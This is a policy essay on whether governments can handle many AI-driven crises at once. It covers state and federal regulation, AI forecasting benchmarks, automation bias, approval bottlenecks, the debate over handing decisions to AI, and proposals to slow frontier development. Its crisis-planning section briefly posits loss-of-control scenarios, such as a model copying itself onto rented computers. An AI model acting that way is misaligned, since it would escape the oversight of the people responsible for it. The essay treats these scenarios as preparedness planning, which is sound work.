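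California therefore had binding rules in force almost a year before the end of 2026, while Congress still had only proposals. California's law required no time from the president, but the dispute over who should regulate took up a good deal of federal attention and led to an executive order and several rounds of legislation. Nobody has measured whether the states saved the federal government more work than the dispute created. The Ostroms' model also assumes a central mechanism for settling conflicts. Because the federal government was a party to this one, that role falls to the courts, which are slow. Illinois has barred its own cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

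### What the states cannot do

On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. States can't impose export controls. They also can't negotiate a treaty with China to limit AI, and they lack the intelligence agencies that would learn of a foreign attack.

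The episode is not a clear success for central direction. Bullock describes a government that was caught by surprise and had to improvise with legal powers designed for other purposes. He concludes that the US government should start building expertise now, because it will probably have to handle the most serious cases and can't acquire that expertise in a few days.

Illinois's audits illustrate the gap in expertise. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Ostrom described a similar problem in carbon trading, where a study of 93 projects found that most of the consultants hired to check them lacked the necessary knowledge and were overworked. But that scheme operated under a global treaty, so bad auditing is not limited to small jurisdictions.

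A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of careless ones. Bullock admits that the Commerce Department, which would oversee much of this, might not make it a priority. This is a good reason to keep state laws alongside federal ones, because states can still act if federal officials lose interest.

### Which challenges suit which arrangement

How far harm spreads can reverse the answer. Imagine 50 centres that each have a 1% chance of making a disastrous error, and a clumsier central authority that decides once for everyone and has a 5% chance. If each centre's errors harm only its own people, and the centres are equal in size, the average person faces a 1% risk with many centres and a 5% risk with one. But if an error anywhere harms everyone, the chance of disaster with 50 independent centres is

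1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

compared with 5% under the central authority. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem "weakest link" in 1983, with the example of an island whose flood protection depends on its lowest dike. He called the reverse case "best shot", where one success is enough for everyone, as with a vaccine that others can copy.

The central authority has this advantage only if it can strengthen the weakest link. If it only orders 50 laboratories to be careful, any one of them could still cause an accident.

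Local people can respond fastest to what they see in front of them, but 50 governments take a long time to agree on a common measure. If harm develops quickly and is likely to cross borders, someone needs to already have the authority to act when the crisis begins.

| Challenge | Does harm spread? | How fast? | Could one failure be fatal for everyone? | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
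| Sale of DNA that could make a pathogen | Worldwide | Weeks, once an outbreak starts | Possibly | One binding minimum standard, ideally international; many places watching for outbreaks |
| Cyberattacks on utilities | Yes, through shared software | Minutes to days | Unlikely | Local operators act at once; a centre shares warnings |
| Job losses from automation | Partly | Months to years | No | States try different kinds of support; national government helps pay |
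| Damage to public knowledge | Yes | Years | No, but hard to reverse | Many independent institutions, since one official judge of truth could mislead everyone |
| Claims to resources in space | Worldwide | Years | Possibly, if early claims become permanent | Treaty |

These are judgements, and a challenge can move between rows. A cyberattack that disabled several countries' power grids for months would need much more central direction than an attack on one water company.

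Frontier AI models have features that favour both central direction and many decision centres. A dangerous model released in one state is soon available in all of them. This makes safety a weakest-link problem and favours at least a national minimum. But nobody yet knows which safety requirements work best, which favours letting states experiment. A federal "floor" would meet both needs because it sets a minimum and lets states demand more, whereas a "ceiling" stops them from going further. Developers have an understandable reason to prefer a ceiling, since a floor leaves them with several sets of rules, but a ceiling also locks in rules based on what Congress understood when it voted.

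### Who watches for interactions

A serious objection to having many decision centres is that each may handle its own problem well while nobody notices how the problems affect one another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators each supervised particular firms, and none was responsible for the system as a whole. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments held by many large banks, so its near-collapse threatened all of them at once.

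A central government can pay uneven attention to AI and overlook some risks. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used an AI model to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents by the risks and sectors they covered. The documents rarely covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and they gave relatively little attention to finance and healthcare, which a panel of 272 experts had rated highly vulnerable. Other laws may fill some of these gaps, and the study measured what the documents discuss, not how well AI is governed.

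A central body can watch for interactions between crises without giving orders. After the financial crisis, the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board, which can issue warnings and recommendations but can't compel national regulators. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. In September 2022 the board issued its first general warning about the financial system, because war, energy prices and inflation could combine to put the system under severe stress. A similar body for AI could tell a state's biosecurity officials that a cyberattack had diverted the specialists they were counting on, and leave them to decide what to do.

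Advice is not enough when a decision centre has a reason to ignore it and its neighbours suffer the consequences. In March 2021 Merkel and the German state premiers agreed that districts would tighten their Covid-19 restrictions again if infections rose above a set level. Several states did not follow through. In April the federal parliament made the rule binding and automatic in any district where weekly new cases exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, and set it to expire at the end of June.

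## Tests of AI systems as a way to widen decision bandwidth

AI could help people deal more quickly with the problems it makes arrive faster. Much of a leader's work is forecasting, analysis, bargaining and routine decisions, and software might do some of it. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 such tools that near-term AI could support. One would prepare briefings with the facts needed for a decision. Another would negotiate for each side, using confidential information that neither has to show the other. A third would settle disputes quickly and cheaply, which could keep them from reaching a leader, much as James Byrnes did for Roosevelt.

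### From a vague worry to a probability

The tool closest to existing technology is "ambient superforecasting". Superforecasters are the few people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually accurate at predicting world events. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a system that would let anyone get a forecast of that quality as easily as they search the web. A minister could ask it, for example, whether hackers might cut off the country's water.

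1. The tool turns the worry into questions with definite answers. One might be whether a cyberattack will leave at least 100,000 people without tap water for a full day before the end of next year.
2. It looks for similar past cases. If 20 comparable countries suffered three such attacks in five years (an invented figure), the starting estimate is 3% a year.
3. It searches for anything that makes this case different, including private information from the user, and adjusts the estimate. An unrepaired flaw in the country's pumping stations would raise it.
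4. It explains the answer and warns the minister where the precise question may differ from the original worry. An attack that contaminated the water without cutting it off, for example, would not count.

This could save a lot of time and money, since a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But the second step depends on similar past cases, and Forethought admits that some of the most important questions have few of them.

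### Forecasting contests

AI forecasters improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026. The Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site, is open to both people and bots. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and a human was second. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the news agency AFP reported. No AI had won it before.

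Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 on the questions from May to August. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

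Forecast accuracy depends heavily on which bot is used. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a government that bought an average system would get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, scores accuracy on a scale where 100 means complete confidence and no mistakes, and 50 is the score for always answering "50%". *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to every outcome that occurred would score 68.9. A leader with the best available forecasts, human or artificial, would therefore still face a lot of uncertainty.

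The tie on ForecastBench is less certain than the one on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas superforecasters rightly ignored one flurry of news about the US Federal Reserve. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and one well-chosen example is weak evidence. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which had disappeared by the summer.

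### Questions that leaders ask

A leader choosing between options needs to know what would happen under each one, but the contests mostly test unconditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

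A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose a tool forecasts that an outbreak is more likely if the government imposes emergency controls on DNA synthesis. That could be correct even if the controls are harmless, because a government is more likely to impose them when its intelligence agencies have detected a threat. It is hard to test whether a tool can separate causation from correlation, since nobody can rerun history. The institute's researchers are therefore using a strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

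Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this case alone proves little. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. A government should trust these tools least on when an intelligence explosion will come, which is what it would most want to know when preparing for one.

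Harford raises a different objection, that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes people think. A planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to argue about possible futures, and someone who receives only the final number misses that argument. This would matter most in a fast crisis, when a minister who had already thought through the options could act sooner.

The tests of AI in negotiation and group decisions are further from real government. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups of British people discuss divisive policies. An AI system drafted statements that each group might agree on, and participants preferred them to human mediators' drafts 56% of the time. Unlike these participants, negotiators of an arms treaty would have a great deal to lose by agreeing, and good reason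 to give a shared mediator false information.

### The queue moves to approval

Producing advice faster does not speed up its approval. Suppose a minister can review ten proposals a week and the staff can draft eight. If AI cuts drafting time to a tenth but each review takes as long as before, the staff can draft 80 proposals a week, while the minister can still decide only ten. Drafting ten times as fast therefore increases the number of decisions by at most a quarter, from eight a week to ten.

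It could also make things worse, because slow drafting had protected the minister from too many proposals. If the staff send 9.5 proposals a week, the average time to a decision rises to two weeks, and if they send twelve, the backlog grows by two every week.

The staff could instead keep sending eight and use the spare time to improve them, for instance by settling disagreements between departments beforehand. If that made each review a fifth shorter, the minister could decide 12.5 a week, and the average time to a decision would fall from three and a half days to about a day and a half. The same software can therefore relieve or overwhelm a leader, depending on whether the office uses it to improve proposals or to produce more of them.

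Two British trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 show why time saved on tasks is a poor measure of AI's benefit. In the Government Digital Service's trial, 20,000 officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found that its staff saved time on some tasks, but found no robust evidence that they became more productive. Current models are far better, so these results are weak evidence of what AI can now do. But self-reported savings still don't show whether anyone reached a decision sooner. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments benefit only when they also change their routines and make clear who is responsible. That is plausible, though the paper proposes a framework without testing it.

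### Reviewing less

A minister could also spend less time on each proposal by trusting the AI that wrote it. Whether that is wise depends on how reliable the AI is and whether people notice when it is wrong.

According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Xavier summarises, leading AI systems excelled in difficult fields but still failed at some tasks that look simpler, including some kinds of counting and spatial reasoning. A minister who has seen a tool solve a hard problem therefore can't assume it will handle one that looks easier.

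Spot checks can easily miss errors when the error rate is low. If an AI system makes 100 routine decisions and three are wrong, an official who checks ten at random has a 73% chance of finding no errors.

People who check an AI's output may still defer to it, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

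Evidence on officials is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal had just shown that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm to select claims for checking. The comparison also doesn't show whether participants followed either kind of advice too much or too little.

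Officials can ignore good advice too. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky after the state required judges to consider a statistical risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. A government short of time saves none if its officials redo all the work, but officials who accept everything add no protection against bad advice.

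### Agents that check one another

If human reviewers are the bottleneck, an office could have AI agents review one another's work. Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of errors. Three equally careful checkers working independently would together miss only 0.1%. But if each relies on the others and misses half the errors, 12.5% get through, which is more than one careful checker would miss.

Copies of the same model may also miss the same errors, so extra checkers could help less than the figure for independent ones suggests.

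An office could make one agent responsible for the final check, so that it isn't missed because several agents share the work. But if that agent must ask a human about every serious problem it finds, some problems will again have to wait for a human's attention.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The surest way to shorten an approval queue is to stop requiring approval. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies publicly disagreed about doing this. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

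Supporters of this view often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on human control causes deaths. Critics answer that each handover makes the next one easier, until people have given up their free will. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

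Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He compared the question to the old argument for autocracy and said that efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society, which he too called "a terrible idea", and AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, describes Amodei's view of AI completing such tasks as mixed. Amodei would accept limits on AI that builds its successors too autonomously, and slower deployment where people need time to adjust to job losses. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the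 same products.

The three men's stated positions on AI government are close, but the report and the reply are harder to reconcile on particular decisions. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", though he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Axios published the report and stands by it.

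Many of the decisions that overload a government fall between driving a car and governing a country. They include which hospital gets the last ventilators and whether to disconnect a power company that hackers may have breached. The argument from self-driving cars works best where there are many similar cases and everyone agrees on what counts as a bad result. Driving meets both conditions, but dividing ventilators between regions meets neither very well. People disagree, for example, about whether to favour the young, the sickest or the places that have waited longest. Ministers could settle that question once and let software apply the answer, which would save them time and still leave the choice of values to them.

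Overloaded decision-makers could also lose control of decisions without meaning to. A minister who has time to read ten proposals but signs 80 is formally in control of all of them, even though 70 went unread. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore". A law that requires human approval would not prevent this loss of control unless it also limited how many decisions one person could approve.

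### Trust has to come before the crisis

A leader is unlikely to stake a country's safety on a tool that nobody has used before. Forethought thinks trust should rest on a track record, but a track record takes time to build, and some tools may attract little demand until they are very good. Someone inside each organisation also has to risk their reputation to get a tool adopted.

A forecasting tool can build a track record quickly on short-term questions. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main rankings 50 days after submission. Testing forecasts of rare dangers takes far longer. Suppose a tool gives each of 20 possible disasters a 5% chance of happening within a year. About one should happen if the tool is right, and about two if the true risk is twice as high, so even after a full year the government could hardly tell whether the tool was right. A set of 100 such forecasts would be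 a better test, because the government would expect five disasters or ten, but the developer would probably have replaced the model before the year was over.

Scenario tools are harder to test, because nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until that year. Developers can test them on past events, using models trained only on data from before those events, but a tool that explains the 2008 financial crisis well may still fail on a kind of crisis that has never happened.

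Forethought warns that overconfidence in AI systems could lead to bad decisions, and recommends publishing where they do well and where they do badly. Officials could build that record by testing the systems on routine work, such as forecasting hospital admissions, and comparing the results with their own judgement before an emergency forces them to choose whether to rely on them. Offices already near capacity would find this hardest, because testing has no deadline and is easy to postpone.

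## The AI record of 2025 and 2026 compared with past multi-crisis periods

People outside the US government can list the AI matters that reached federal officials in late 2026 and see who had to deal with more than one, but they can't measure how close the government's leaders came to the limit of what they could handle. The log below covers November 2026, an unusually busy month. It includes anything within federal responsibilities, whether or not anyone made a decision on it that month.

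| Date | Matter | Who had to deal with it | Shared with other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All month | Authors and news publishers pursue copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft | Federal judges | Nobody |
| During November | Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes legal limits on frontier developers; Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that builds better AI | Congress, White House | Congress, president |
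| During November | Outages hit banks, flights and email, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI | Cybersecurity and transport agencies | Cybersecurity agencies |
| Early November | Google DeepMind announces two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA encryption | Standards and cybersecurity agencies | Cybersecurity agencies |
| 3 November | Midterm elections follow a campaign with many AI-made advertisements, including deepfakes | Election regulators, Congress | Congress |
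| 5 November | The Nasdaq share index falls 5.5% | Treasury, Federal Reserve, market regulators | Treasury secretary, market regulators |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public for the first time | Market regulators | Market regulators |
| By 20 November | Presidents Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | President, Treasury secretary | Both |
| By 28 November | Washington tightens a ban on Chinese companies | Executive branch | Probably the president |

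The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is a clear example of a shared decision-maker. He is one of the first officials investors look to when markets fall, and two weeks after the drop of 5 November he was returning from the talks in China. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he said the two presidents want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

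Jay Clayton chairs the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, and is also director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Lloyd George avoided this combination of jobs by not giving most members of his war cabinet departments to run.

At least one event in the record affected another. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters reported that investors sold AI shares partly because they feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

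### Why a full month is not proof of overload

The log shows only what arrived, but load also depends on how much the officials could handle. Nine matters is few for a government whose legislature alone held about 117 hearings a month between 1996 and 2006. Nobody has made a similar log for a quiet month, so the count has no baseline. It also depends on who makes the list, since one person might enter Amodei's and Casar's proposals separately and another might combine the market fall and Anthropic's share sale.

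The entries also differ widely in how much work they created. The main decision on the encryption weaknesses was more than a decade old, since American standards-setters had already told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013. Officials may still have had to hunt for old equipment. Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, but market regulators have a standard procedure for such sales. The copyright suits went to judges who had no part in the talks with China.

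The public record contains delays of the kind that overload can cause, but it rarely gives the reasons for them. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that set out four safety commitments without dates. The dates were added 65 days later, on 3 December. An election, the trip to China and a falling stock market may have distracted officials, but bargaining with six rival companies could easily take two months without those distractions. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes another delay, to a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory body for developers of the most advanced models. That draft may have stalled because officials had no time for it or because powerful people disliked it.

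The president issued five orders on AI in a year, so his office was able to act. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* officially lists four, dated 30 September, 24 November and 11 December 2025 and 2 June 2026, and he issued the other on the day of the accord. But signing an order takes much less of a president's time than making sure that agencies carry it out.

The accord passed much of the work to the companies. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation.

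This moved some of the bunching from officials to company heads. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. New state laws take effect the next day, and by 31 January the companies must have minimum internal standards in place. Some of the work may also come back to Washington. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight in the coming year and advises companies to make sure their voluntary promises match what they tell Congress and regulators.

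### How far policy lags behind AI

Researchers have better evidence that governments are slow than that they are overloaded. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Rules can go out of date in the meantime. For example, the training thresholds in the new state laws don't capture the improvements developers have learned to get by letting a model use more computing power when it answers.

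Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for good evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Acting early can also add to officials' workload, because rules written on thin evidence are more likely to need rewriting. In the queueing models, decisions that come back for rework can cancel out everything a leader gained by deciding faster.

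Hung and colleagues, whose study of 684 federal documents showed thin coverage of finance and healthcare, also give three examples of the time between a bill's proposal and its enactment: 435, 445 and 664 days. The longest delay was more than six times the interval between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was less than 100 days. But the three examples are not an average, they leave out bills that never passed, and none was an emergency measure. The 664-day bill dealt with flood forecasting and mentioned AI as a possible research priority. The examples show how slowly Congress can move on non-urgent business.

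The risks that the documents discuss are more relevant to the simultaneity claim. The table gives counts from the same study, which ends in January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it, of 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive pressure among developers | 251 | 41 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 |
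| Polluted information and loss of a shared reality | 41 | 12 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| AI agents interacting with one another | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Concentrated power and damaged public knowledge are the clearest upstream challenges. Only 3% of the documents mention concentration of power, and only one covers it in detail. Public knowledge gets more coverage if disinformation is counted as part of it. The collection mostly leaves out laws that don't mention AI, so the table would not include the US Constitution, which is largely about preventing the concentration of power. Still, the counts suggest that federal officials have written least about some of the failures that would do the most damage to everything else.

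European experts expect AI to keep outpacing policy. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024. Of those who answered the question, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nobody thought it unlikely. One dissenter argued that regulation exists to set values that new technology must respect, so it doesn't have to keep pace with each invention. The survey is a weak basis for a forecast because only 22 of the 203 people invited answered that round, and only two of them came from industry.

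The experts' advice was more useful than their forecast. When they rated ways to keep Europe's AI law up to date, they scored giving the authorities enough money and staff to enforce it highest, ahead of flexible definitions or test schemes for new products. Those resources would also help the authorities handle a heavier workload. In another question, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, the approach the US government chose two years later.

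A rule can also create work faster than the government adds staff to handle it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. If six companies each released three such models a year and every assessment took the full 30 days, the assessments would total 540 days a year. One team would fall steadily behind, while two teams would be busy 74% of the time and would still struggle if several companies launched models in the same month.

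### Planning for crises that nobody can predict

Governments usually prepare for crises by ranking risks according to likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. It proposes that governments instead ask what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down?

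Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: engineered biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario with each of the eight combinations. For each government capability, raters then ask whether it applies to the scenario, whether officials could use it soon enough, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and what harm it might do. Finally, a government picks a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only those that could stop the worst disasters.

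In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are only illustrative. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising government institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%. The team also judged that existing agencies could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but were much less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power.

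The approach could save a great deal of decision time because one investment would serve many crises. However, the pilot rates capabilities against one scenario at a time, and two simultaneous crises are most likely to both need the capabilities that serve the most scenarios. Two crises picked at random will both call for a capability 81% of the time if 90% of scenarios call for it, but only 9% of the time if 30% do. A government that follows this method should therefore give its highest-ranked capabilities spare staff.

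A simultaneous crisis would most impair the response to loss-of-control scenarios. Some of these scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability independently has a 95% chance of being ready, there is a 54% chance that all 12 are ready. If another crisis lowers each capability's chance to 90%, the chance that all 12 are ready falls to 28%.

### Four periods compared

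The table compares a fast AI transition with three earlier periods. The 1940 to 1945 entries refer mainly to Britain and the United States, and the 1970s entries to Britain.

| | 1940 to 1945 | 1970s | 2020 to 2023 | Fast AI transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shocks | Dozens, nearly all within one war | A handful, including two oil shocks and the miners' disputes | About six large ones | Perhaps ten grand challenges, each with its own emergencies |
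| Shared cause | Yes, the war | Partly; dear oil raised inflation and strengthened the miners | Partly; the pandemic caused shortages, but the war in Ukraine was separate | Largely, through progress in AI |
| Warning time | Years for the war, hours for some attacks | Weeks or months for strikes, little for the 1973 oil shock | Weeks for Covid-19, about three months for the invasion | Years in general, perhaps days for a particular danger |
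| Reversibility | Armies could retake territory; deaths were permanent | Mostly reversible | Economies largely recovered; deaths were permanent | Some failures could be permanent for everyone |
| Opponents who exploit distraction | Yes, enemy states | Unions had more leverage when fuel was short | Yes, hostile states and criminals | Yes, and possibly AI systems too |
| Could leaders shed load? | Yes, quickly, while the war lasted | Yes, over about two decades | Partly; the hardest decisions came back | Routine work, yes; the gravest dangers, mostly no |

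These are judgements about broad periods, and someone else could count the shocks differently. Historians remember these periods because they were difficult, so the table can't show how often governments get through a busy period without trouble.

The AI case differs most from the others in whether mistakes can be reversed. Britain's government lost authority at an election in 1974, and weak governments followed for several years, but the country could try other policies later. Governments that reacted late to Covid-19 in the spring had a chance to do better in the autumn. If a regime used AI to make its power permanent, nobody could correct the mistake. Democracies' record of getting through crises despite their mistakes is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it consists of crises after which people could try again.

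The wartime cases also show how an opponent can exploit distraction. Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina in September 1940, three months after France's surrender to Germany left it unable to defend its colonies. In May 2021, during the pandemic, criminals shut down much of the Irish health service's computer system and demanded a ransom. The attack might have happened anyway, since such gangs were active worldwide, but hospitals under strain had more reason to pay. A long AI transition would give opponents plenty of time to prepare for such moments.

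General warnings, even years ahead, help only if officials use quiet periods to prepare. People have written about most of the AI challenges for years, but the British government had also ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious hazard for years before it set aside its preparation work.

War resembles the AI case most closely in having one dominant cause, but acting on that cause helps leaders only if it does less harm than the crises it would prevent. In May 1940, British ministers considered exploring peace terms, which could in principle have removed most of their government's load with a single decision. They decided against it because they thought Britain would have to give up too much.

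### One cause behind many challenges

If progress in AI drives most of the challenges, slowing it would reduce many of them at once. Suppose a leader can decide ten matters a week and receives 9.5, of which 6.5 result from progress in AI. In the simple queueing model, the average matter takes two weeks from arrival to decision. If AI progress slows by 30% and the number of AI matters falls in proportion, the leader receives 7.55 matters a week and the average time falls to about three days. Delegating three in ten AI matters would have the same effect on the queue, but the leader would need suitable people to take them, and some matters would come back.

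Slowing down would also give institutions more time for each decision. Delegation reduces their load but doesn't extend deadlines, and faster procedures help them meet deadlines but may let more mistakes through. A slower pace would help with both problems and give each government longer to train specialists before it needed them.

The calculation assumes that AI issues stop arriving when progress slows, which is only partly true. If developers stopped training new models, companies and criminals would keep finding uses for existing ones, and job losses and fraud could still increase for years. Slowing frontier development would help most with dangers that require abilities no current model has.

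Challenges with a common cause can still arrive at different times. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect any rapid acceleration to begin in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and to reach messier areas later. On this view, cyberattacks would come before technologies that need factories or long trials. If one breakthrough led to ten challenges with delays spread evenly over five years, a government would face two new ones a year, which would be demanding but much easier to handle than ten in the same month.

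The opposite danger is a fault that affects many places at once. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw could cause failures in all of them. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Slowing AI would do little about these simultaneous failures. Hospitals and banks would need backups that don't rely on the same models, and ways to work without AI for a few days.

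### Proposals to slow the pace

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter implies that governments must build the ability to slow development before they need it, which fits the evidence that offices near capacity postpone this kind of preparation.

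In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

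The effect of the wait would depend on how fast AI was already advancing. The table assumes that the wait adds its full length to the time between model generations.

| Time between generations without a wait | Fewer generations a year with 60 days | Fewer generations a year with 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14% | 20% |
| Six months | 25% | 33% |
| One month | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait would therefore slow progress most during an intelligence explosion, when leaders would have the least time, and would make little difference in a year of slow progress. Nobody would have to predict when the acceleration would start. But companies might respond by making each generation a bigger step, or by releasing many small improvements that don't count as "much stronger". They might also do other necessary work during the wait, which would then delay them by less than its full length.

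The wait would help an overloaded government only if officials used it to read the risk assessments and decide whether to block the next training run, perhaps for several companies at once. The rule for missed deadlines is crucial. If training may go ahead unless the government objects, dangerous projects will get through when officials are overloaded. If training needs approval, safe projects will be delayed too, and companies will press ministers to intervene.

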